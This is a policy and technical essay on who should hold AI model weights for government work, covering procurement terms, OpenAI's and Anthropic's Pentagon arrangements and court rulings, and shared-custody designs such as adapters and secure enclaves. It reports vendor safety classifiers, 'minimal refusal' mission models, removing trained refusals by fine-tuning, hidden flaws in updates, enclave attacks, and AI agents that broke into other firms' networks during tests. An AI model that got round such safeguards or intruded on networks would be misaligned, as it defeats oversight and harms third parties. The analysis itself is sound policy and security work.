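A second difficulty arises when the contract ends. Suppose a health agency pays for a model fine-tuned on patients' records, and the contract expires after three years. If the vendor deletes the model, the records are safer but the agency loses its investment. If the agency orders the vendor to hand over the file, it has custody of the model but may no longer have the right to run it, because its licence to the vendor's base weights has expired.

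The March draft allows the parties to change the ownership and licence terms for an individual order. An agency that wants to keep a fine-tuned model should negotiate these terms before training starts, because it will have less bargaining power once its data is in the vendor's file. It needs a right to receive the complete file, a licence to run the base weights for as long as it uses the fine-tuned version, and permission to retrain the model and move it to other machines.

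The Business Software Alliance also objects to the deletion rules, arguing that removing particular data from a trained model isn't feasible and that vendors need to keep some data for legal, audit and backup purposes. The first objection is a good reason to keep government data out of a model that serves other customers. It does not apply to a separate copy fine-tuned for one agency, because the vendor can delete the whole file. An exception for backups would be risky for such a copy, since one forgotten backup could hold every secret the model memorised.

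### Which rights the Pentagon should buy

The Defense Department has had similar problems with aircraft. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain some weapon systems as planned, including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter. The department calls such dependence on the original manufacturer "vendor lock".

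In August 2025 the department published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes. Trope explains that the department usually seeks rights to the data it needs to operate and maintain a system and to train people to use it. These rights do not normally cover upgrades, yet a military AI system may need frequent changes to deal with new threats. The guide is therefore meant to secure rights that last for a system's whole life, so that another company or the department's own staff can modify it.

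The right to operate a model requires the weights and a licence to run them. The right to upgrade it requires permission to fine-tune, along with the software and data used for earlier fine-tuning. For upgrades, weights are more useful than an aircraft without its drawings, because an agency can fine-tune them without knowing how the vendor built the base model, but it could not build the next base model from them.

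Vendors and their customers disagree about how much the government should own. The Business Software Alliance would let the vendor own custom work and license it to the government for the length of the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) proposes a compromise based on existing procurement rules. The government would get unlimited rights to use, change and redistribute the custom work, and the vendor could reuse it for any purpose without asking permission.

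The compromise suits ordinary software, where a second user does not harm the first. It would be dangerous for a model trained on restricted data, because a vendor that reused the weights could spread any data the model had memorised. The coalition's members mostly want to protect reusable tools such as prompts and workflow templates. A contract could let them keep those tools while barring any reuse of the fine-tuned weights.

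For secure custody, the department needs a lasting right to run, change and move its copy of the base model, and a ban on other copies, but it does not need to own the model. Secrecy law already restricts who may hold a classified file, regardless of who owns the intellectual property in it. Trope calls the department's strategy "conflicted" because, within five months of publishing the guide, the department had a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses and turned to threats and penalties.

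### France's armed forces and England's health service

France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral in December 2025. It gives the armed forces and several public research bodies, including the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, and the ministry says the systems will run on infrastructure under French control.

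Weights in a French company's data centre would also be under French control, so French control does not guarantee that the ministry itself holds them. But Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and the ministry can hold those outright regardless of the agreement. Choosing a domestic vendor also reduces the risk that a foreign government will cut off updates. An agency can't remove that risk by holding a copy of today's weights.

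NHS England's Foresight project shows that public custody does not establish that a public body may use the data for training. Inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a trusted research environment, researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on de-identified records of about 57 million people to predict events such as hospital admissions. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing, while NHS England kept control of the records and the model.

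The training data included information from family doctors that NHS England had collected for research on Covid-19. Doctors' representatives at the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them about using it to train an AI model, and NHS England paused the project in 2025. The dispute was about whether permission to use the records for Covid-19 research covered the training, and did not involve any theft or leak of the weights.

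Public custody made the pause simple because the researchers had no outside copies to recall and NHS England did not need a vendor's agreement. If NHS England had sent the records to a company for training, it would have had to rely on the company to stop using the model and account for every copy.

### The case for government custody

The strongest reason for an agency to hold the weights is that fewer outsiders can leak its secrets, including the questions its staff ask. If analysts suddenly ask a model about one port, the query log alone could reveal a planned operation. GSA's final clause addresses this risk by protecting records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, notes that the clause's definition closely follows a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. When an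 agency runs the model itself, such records stay on its own machines.

Government custody removes the vendor's employees and systems as possible sources of leaks, but it relies entirely on the agency's own security. It does not prevent leaks by government staff or stop a cleared user from learning secrets from another compartment.

An agency with its own copy of the weights can keep working if the vendor goes bankrupt, withdraws the model or quarrels with the government. Of the arguments for government custody, continuity is the closest to the Pentagon's concerns about vendor lock. Los Alamos could keep using o3 in circumstances like those that cut parts of the National Security Agency off from Mythos 5. Continuity matters more as people come to rely on a model. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told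 Vox.

Contract law gives an agency some of the same protection without custody. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working while a claim is pending. But the clause does not require the contractor to renew. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, Google carried on with the contract but did not seek follow-on work.

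Government custody can also remove a vendor's veto over particular uses. Both GSA drafts forbid systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but state that the vendor does not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A refusal that the vendor trained into the model could therefore remain. An agency with the weights and the right to fine-tune them could remove that refusal without the vendor's help.

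### The case against

Companies know more about running these models than agencies do. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Los Alamos has long run some of the world's most powerful computers, so a smaller agency would probably make more mistakes, including security mistakes, and its model could be less secure than one from a good vendor.

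Models in government custody also tend to become outdated. The Business Software Alliance warns that strict ownership rules could lead vendors to build special government versions that they update less often. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but the o3 example supports the warning. For some work an old model is good enough, and an agency may prefer one whose behaviour does not change without notice. But an agency defending networks against attackers who use newer models has much less reason to accept the delay.

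The remaining objection is that government custody weakens an outside check on how officials use the model. OpenAI said its work with the laboratories on nuclear security would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Once the weights are on an isolated network, the company can review only the uses the laboratory discloses.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that GSA's final clause still leaves officials some room to coerce a vendor for political ends. An agency with its own weights could retrain the model to give the answers its leaders preferred without pressuring anyone, and on a classified network few people outside the agency could notice the change.

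Supporters of government custody can answer that private companies have no democratic mandate to decide what the armed forces may do, and that legislators and courts should set the limits. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir, which sells software to the military, went further in the debate over Maven, arguing that when the choice is between the United States and China, working with the US government is always the ethical decision. But legislators and courts can enforce limits on a secret model only if someone tells them how the agency uses it. Google's employees could protest against Maven because they knew about it. They might never have found out if the Pentagon had trained and run the model alone.

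## Weights held by the vendor

Most agencies that use a leading model buy query access to it, while the vendor or a host working with it keeps the weights. For classified work, the machines running the model must be in a data centre accredited for that level of data, so a vendor cannot connect a classified network to its public chatbot.

A vendor that runs the service decides which version of the model to run and when to replace it. It can also filter out certain questions or answers and withdraw the service. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. A vendor that only delivers the weights to a host has much less control.

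### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, is the fullest public account of the terms.

OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field, such as one on board a drone. The weights therefore stay in data centres, and an enemy who captures a drone does not obtain the model. OpenAI also argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That argument is weaker, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send it to a weapon by radio.

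OpenAI also runs the "safety stack", the controls around the model. These include classifiers, which are usually smaller models that sort text into categories. In a typical set-up:

1. A classifier reads the user's question and scores how likely it is to involve a forbidden use.
2. If the score is too high, the software blocks the question or flags it for a person to review. Otherwise, the model writes an answer.
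3. Another classifier checks the answer before the user sees it.

OpenAI can change what users are able to do by updating its classifiers, without touching the model's weights. It says this lets it independently verify that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. To verify this, someone at the company presumably has to see some of the classified traffic. OpenAI is providing security-cleared engineers and safety researchers, but anyone who can check for misuse could also leak what they see.

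The contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limit on autonomous weapons applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a change in policy might weaken it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, but the only policy with a version date in the published text is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites for its testing rules.

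On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced added contract wording that bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

### The contracts released to The Intercept

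The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts through a freedom of information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot check whether the section gives OpenAI the powers the company describes. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

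According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003 lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the work to be done. The contract defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says the text was an early draft and that it rejected this wording. The Pentagon says the wording is not in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003.

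A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that the text was not final. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it. OpenAI confirmed in its explanation that the department asked for models that rarely refuse, but what the company agreed to supply is still unclear.

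A vendor can use invented or unclassified examples to train a mission model to refuse less often, so the model need not contain secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means little or no safeguards. Alternatively, the model itself may rarely refuse while a separate filter still blocks some requests. Control of the filter would then matter much more, and anyone who obtained the weights without the filter would have a model with few limits.

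### Claude Gov and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic had less technical control over its models on classified networks. In June 2025 it publicly launched Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had developed the models using feedback from government customers. The department used them through partners such as Palantir and Amazon.

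The best evidence on how this worked is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The table compares her findings with OpenAI's description of its agreement.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Record risk scores for prompts but cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates them |
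| What the vendor can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to check for forbidden uses, according to OpenAI |
| Vendor's staff | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help users, with cleared researchers involved |
| Limits on use | Contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract allows all lawful purposes, within stated limits |

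Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining bans. While the bans were in force, the department did not treat them as a security risk, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

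On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would name it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

When the deadline came, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that his order had no legal basis. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two procurement laws.

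### Whether Anthropic could alter an installed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that the department feared Anthropic would secretly alter the next version before delivering it, and that access to an installed model was not its "true concern".

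Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the department used Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector work, explained that once a host has installed the weights, they do not change on their own and Anthropic has no connection to them. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud providers and the department then test it before anyone uses it in operations.

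Lin found that the government had not disputed this evidence. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The concern about updates is better founded. Any vendor could plant a hidden flaw in an update, and tests could miss it, as they could with open-weight models. Moving the weights to a government computer would not remove the flaw. An agency that distrusts an update is safer if it has the right to keep running the old version. Claude Gov's design made that technically possible, since Anthropic could not remove an installed model.

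### The rulings of August and September 2026

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the definition covers covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

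A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

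Lin had described similar incidents as minor. In the refusals she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software supplier, but the company did nothing to stop the use. Amodei later told the department he had no objection.

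The appeals court's reasoning applies whether or not Anthropic could reach an installed model, because a restriction trained into the weights works without any connection to the vendor. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that Katsas set aside the question of a kill switch at the May hearing and said the model the department would need in three months mattered as much as the one it was using. Government custody of the weights would therefore have addressed his concern only if the department could also retrain the model and obtain new versions.

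The ruling worries other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk, which leaves contractors uncertain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

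On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Meanwhile, the ruling under § 4713 allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems, even though Anthropic won under the other law.

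### Changing vendors

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department therefore kept moving its work to other vendors. About 90% had moved by September, and Palantir's work, including the Maven system, had moved months earlier.

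Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to disconnect each tool that relied on Claude and obtain security approval for its replacement, though a source close to Palantir told the magazine that installing a different model was simple. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, warned that users had learned to spot Claude's mistakes and might keep looking for those while missing the new model's different ones.

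A model trained on classified reports would have been harder to replace, because the department would have had to repeat the fine-tuning on another company's base model. The department would also have had to agree with Anthropic and the hosts on what to do with the old weights.

### After the vendor's model has learned secrets

The kind of training the Pentagon was discussing in March 2026 would change who at the vendor could work on its own model. If the fine-tuned weights are classified, only employees with the right clearance and a need to know may examine them. An engineer who built the base model might have neither. If the fine-tuned model gave strange answers, that engineer could try to reproduce the fault in a copy trained on invented records, but could not examine the classified weights.

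The vendor also has to keep the fine-tuned model separate from its commercial one. New base weights and software can go into the classified environment, but anything that might contain restricted data should go through a classification review before it leaves. This includes the fine-tuned weights, any adapters, copies saved during training, users' questions and the model's answers.

If a vendor's safety classifier blocks harmless questions about a secret operation and cleared staff retrain it on those questions, its weights may then contain restricted data, so the vendor can't reuse it for commercial customers. Developing classifiers outside the classified environment with invented examples would be safer, even if they worked less well.

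Employees can also carry information out of the classified environment. The 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained allow briefings for all four companies on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". An engineer may hear about a secret mission in a briefing and then return to work on the commercial model. Secrecy rules still bind that engineer, but the company cannot separate what people know as cleanly as it separates files. It could reduce the risk by assigning different staff to the two models.

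Withdrawing also becomes more complicated for the vendor. A vendor that ends a contract can normally switch off its service, but it could not take a classified model back to its ordinary offices. The contract has to settle who deletes or keeps the weights, as GSA's standard clause tries to do.

Training a model on secrets could also strengthen the government's legal position in a dispute with the vendor. The risks listed in § 4713 include someone using access to a product to "extract data". Citing this risk would be a weak argument against a vendor with no access to its installed model, but a much stronger one if the vendor's staff could reach weights trained on intelligence reports.

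### Why an agency might leave the weights with the vendor

The vendor's engineers have more experience with the model than an agency's staff, and can often recognise faults the staff have never seen. But this experience does not guarantee that they can contain the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents broke into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf, speaking to The Intercept, cited these incidents to question whether the companies are fit to help design safeguards.

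Agencies can also get newer models without waiting for a delivery, and Michael told reporters that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. This advantage is smaller on classified networks, where every new version needs testing and approval. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Vendor custody can also preserve the outside check on misuse that government custody weakens, but only if the vendor can see how its model is used. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic had rules against certain uses but could not see whether anyone broke them.

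A vendor that can see misuse must also be willing to object to it. The Pentagon contracts signed in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, and other vendors have seen the supply risk ban on Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, vendors will probably be less willing to use whatever powers their contracts give them.

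### Dependence, veto and secrecy

Michael now thinks relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Vincent quotes him as saying that the department's main aim is to have several. This is a good remedy for models that only answer questions. But if the department trained each one on the same intelligence archive, it would have several files containing the same secrets, perhaps in several companies' clouds, and would have to weigh the risk of losing a vendor against the risk of another leak.

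Critics also object to giving private companies a say in military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor plans no sabotage.

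Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions. It wanted to decide what it would sell, and it stated its limits before the department signed a new contract. A known limit in a contract is less dangerous than a hidden switch, because commanders can plan around it or buy another product. But the objection has some merit during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits. Even so, a commander could hardly wait for a company's approval during an operation, so the department and the company should agree on any exceptions before the model goes into use.

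The remaining objection is that the vendor would hold the government's secrets. Contractors have held classified information for decades, and the clearance system exists partly to vet them. But an aircraft manufacturer usually needs only the secrets for its own project, while a vendor with a model trained on a whole intelligence archive would hold material from many compartments in one file.

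## Custody shared between government and vendor

To hold the fine-tuned weights, an agency has to obtain the vendor's base model, which is often unpublished. Leaving the weights with the vendor means that it also holds the agency's secrets. Several designs divide control so that neither side can use or take the trained model alone. Most working examples come from commercial AI and model testing rather than intelligence work.

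### Keeping the adapter and the base model apart

The simplest arrangement is for the vendor to keep the base model and the agency to keep an adapter trained on the restricted data. In the LoRA method, each adapted table of the finished model is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is the vendor's frozen table, with *d* rows and *d* columns, and *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin tables, of rank *r*.

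Training usually starts with *B* set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. At each step, the software calculates *G* = ∂L/∂*W*′, which shows how the loss on a batch of restricted records would change with each weight. It then updates only the two thin tables:

*B* becomes *B* − η*GA*ᵀ

*A* becomes *A* − η*B*ᵀ*G*

The records influence *G*, and through it *B* and *A*, but *W* never changes. Its hash is the same before and after training, so the vendor can take the base model back without receiving any secrets. The adapter contains everything the model learned from the records. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports average AUC scores of up to 0.94 for a strong membership attack on LoRA adapters.

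An organisation that has already fine-tuned a whole model can still extract an adapter from it. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the base table from the fine-tuned one and used singular value decomposition to break the difference into simple patterns, ordered by size. It kept only the *r* largest, which together have the form *BA*. The adapter only approximates that difference, and the organisation still has to guard or destroy the original fine-tuned file.

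When the agency stores the adapter and the vendor stores the base model, neither can copy the other's weights. Running the model, however, requires loading both into one computer's memory. If the vendor runs it, the agency has to send over its adapter, and an administrator could copy an 84-megabyte file in less than a second. If the agency runs it, the vendor has to hand over the base model. Training has the same problem, and it also puts the restricted records on that computer.

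The vendor and the agency could split the calculation. For an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, the table's output is *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*), so the vendor could calculate *Wx*, the agency could calculate *B*(*Ax*), and one of them could add the results. This would be slow, because they would have to exchange numbers at every adapted table, and it would gradually reveal both parts. If *d* is 4,096, anyone who sees 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs can solve for the whole table. Each token supplies one input, so in principle about 3,000 words of text could be enough.

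Splitting the model between the agency and the vendor protects stored copies. It also lets either side prevent future use by withholding its part, as long as the other has not kept a copy. If the base model is open-weight, only the agency can do this, because the vendor's part is already public.

### How a secure enclave receives its key

A secure enclave is meant to let a machine run the model while hiding the weights from the machine's operator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that encrypting the stored file is not enough, because the processor has to multiply the actual values of the weights and methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are still impractical for large models. The enclave therefore decrypts the weights, but only in memory that the operating system and its administrators cannot read.

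Before anyone sends the enclave a key, it has to prove which software it is running. This proof is called attestation. A typical key release works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and places the decryption key in a key service, which releases it only under set conditions. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. As the enclave starts, the machine calculates a hash of each layer of software it loads.
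3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it, using the private key.
4. The hardware puts the hashes and the public key into a report and signs it. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
5. The key service checks the signature, makes sure that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of the software the owner has approved.
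6. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

Large models run on graphics processors, so the protection has to extend to those as well. Nvidia's H100 chip supports this directly.

Whoever can change the key service's rules can, in effect, decrypt the model. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, compare three places to put the service. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the company could bypass the rules, and so could an intruder who took over the owner's administrator account. A service on the owner's machine avoids this but is hard to build securely. A service inside the enclave keeps the key there permanently but is also hard to build.

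Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show that the program is safe, so both sides should read its source code, build it independently and check that they get identical files. They also have to withdraw approval from old versions, because an attacker could otherwise run one with a known flaw and still receive the key.

An enclave also cannot protect copies of the weights made before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights immediately after training or training inside an enclave. Training in an enclave is better for shared custody because otherwise one side must trust the other's claim that it destroyed every copy.

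### Requiring a key from each side

With an adapter, the vendor can encrypt the base model under one key and the agency can encrypt the adapter under another, so neither side's key decrypts the other's part. Each side checks the enclave's report before releasing its key, and the enclave then combines the two parts in protected memory.

A fully fine-tuned model is a single file, so it needs a shared key. The agency and the vendor could each choose a random 256-bit number, *K*₁ and *K*₂, and send it to the enclave where training takes place. The enclave would encrypt the finished weights with

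*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Someone who knows only *K*₁ has learned nothing about *K*, because every possible value is still equally likely. To run the model later, a new enclave would need both numbers.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a working system in which two parties share control of an enclave. They used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, with secret questions. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to shut the enclave down. Both parties check the attestation and upload their files, and the enclave runs a job only after both have approved the code. A party can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

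In August, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the system hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilot was an advance because both sides had confidential material to protect.

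It did not fully protect each side from the other, though. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that the team could not open to inspection or limit to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the operating system's builds. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation reports. An intelligence agency that did not trust its vendor would want someone else to do at least some of these jobs.

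The pilot ran on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 140-gigabyte model would need at least two, and the largest models would need clusters. Trask and colleagues name scaling up as their next step. They put the computing overhead below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. The agreements and review would probably take even longer for classified software, because the reviewers would need clearances.

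Commercial versions of shared custody mostly protect the vendor's weights on a customer's premises. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model provider controls the decryption keys, and the customer controls which inputs, outputs and usage data the system may handle. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use its technology this way. But if the weights contain a customer's secrets, the customer should also have a key.

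If a model needs the vendor's key at every start, the vendor can prevent it from starting, which is a serious drawback for an armed force. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, although the company had no technical means of doing so. The two sides could deposit a copy of the vendor's key with a third party, which would release it if the vendor went bankrupt or withdrew in circumstances listed in the contract. The vendor would then have to trust the third party not to give in to government pressure.

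Withholding a key also does not stop an enclave that is already running. To make that possible, the software would have to renew its permission from both sides at intervals, perhaps once a day. Shorter intervals allow a quicker stop but make a network fault more likely to interrupt the service. On a network with no outside connection, the vendor would need a key device inside the secure site and cleared staff to look after it.

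### When the custodian owns the machine

In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on secure enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require physical access to the machine to attach a device to its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers at low cost.

The attacks exploit a compromise in the chips' design. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. Current enclaves encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, but the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and an attacker can learn from the repetition. Sakurai adds in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that on some chips an attacker can steal the key that signs attestation reports and then forge them. Fully fixing these weaknesses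 requires new hardware.

An enclave therefore protects weights much better against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator than against the organisation that owns the machine. Whether the agency or the vendor owns it, the other has to trust the owner not to attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one of these technologies, states that the design assumes a cloud company will not physically tamper with its running machines, even though it treats the same company's software as untrusted.

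The problem is worse for the vendor when the customer is an intelligence agency, because such agencies are among the world's most capable attackers. A contract can forbid the agency to open the machine, but the vendor may have no way to find out whether it did.

Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates listing the identity numbers of the chips they manage. Before releasing a key, a remote party could confirm that a machine belongs to a trusted data centre and not to an attacker who has borrowed its credentials. In tests on Intel machines, the check added about five milliseconds. The check does not help if the trusted organisation is itself the attacker, a case Sakurai explicitly leaves out.

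*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a secure weight module, which would store and run a model entirely inside a tamper-resistant casing. Outsiders could query the model through a very limited interface but could not install general-purpose software. The module is still a proposal, but it would suit shared custody better than current enclaves.

### A separate host

The agency and the vendor can also give both parts to a third organisation. Palantir and Amazon Web Services already acted as intermediaries between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although the model they hosted had not been trained on the department's secrets. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers to host Google's Gemini models on a customer's premises, including on networks with no outside connection.

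A third-party host without an enclave can read and copy everything, so the agency and the vendor have to trust the host instead of each other. It is safer if the host owns the machines and stores only encrypted weights while the agency and the vendor each keep a key. The host would then have to physically attack the machine to get the model, and neither the agency nor the vendor would house the machine.

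The host should be independent of both sides. A company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse an agency's request for a copy, and one that sells its own models may be too interested in a competitor's. The parties could instead choose a non-profit laboratory with cleared staff, although it would probably have less experience with the newest hardware. Any host adds more people who could leak secrets or make mistakes.

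The contract has to state whose instructions the host follows. Copying, retraining and deletion are hard or impossible to undo, so they should require approval from both the agency and the vendor. Pausing the model is harder to settle, because if either side can order a pause, the vendor can interrupt a military operation, but if both have to agree, the vendor cannot stop a use it considers illegal. One compromise would let the vendor order a pause only after a notice period, during which the agency could appeal to a named official or court.

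### A module for each data owner

The designs so far involve gathering all the restricted data in one place for training. FlexOlmo, a modular design from the research institute Ai2, avoids this by having each data owner train its own module. An agency could use it to keep one compartment's reports away from the staff who train on another's.

Shi and colleagues started with a public language model of 7 billion weights. Each layer of the model contains a feedforward network, a block that processes each token separately. Each owner copies these blocks and trains the copies on its own data alongside the frozen originals. Because every owner trains with the same frozen model, the copies become compatible with it and so, indirectly, with one another. When Shi and colleagues trained the copies without the frozen originals, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

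If *x* represents a token, the layer's output is

*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) · *M*ᵢ(*x*)

where *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of module *i*, *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the share the router gives it, and the sum covers only the modules the router selects. The router compares *x* with one vector (a list of numbers) per module. This vector starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner refines it during training.

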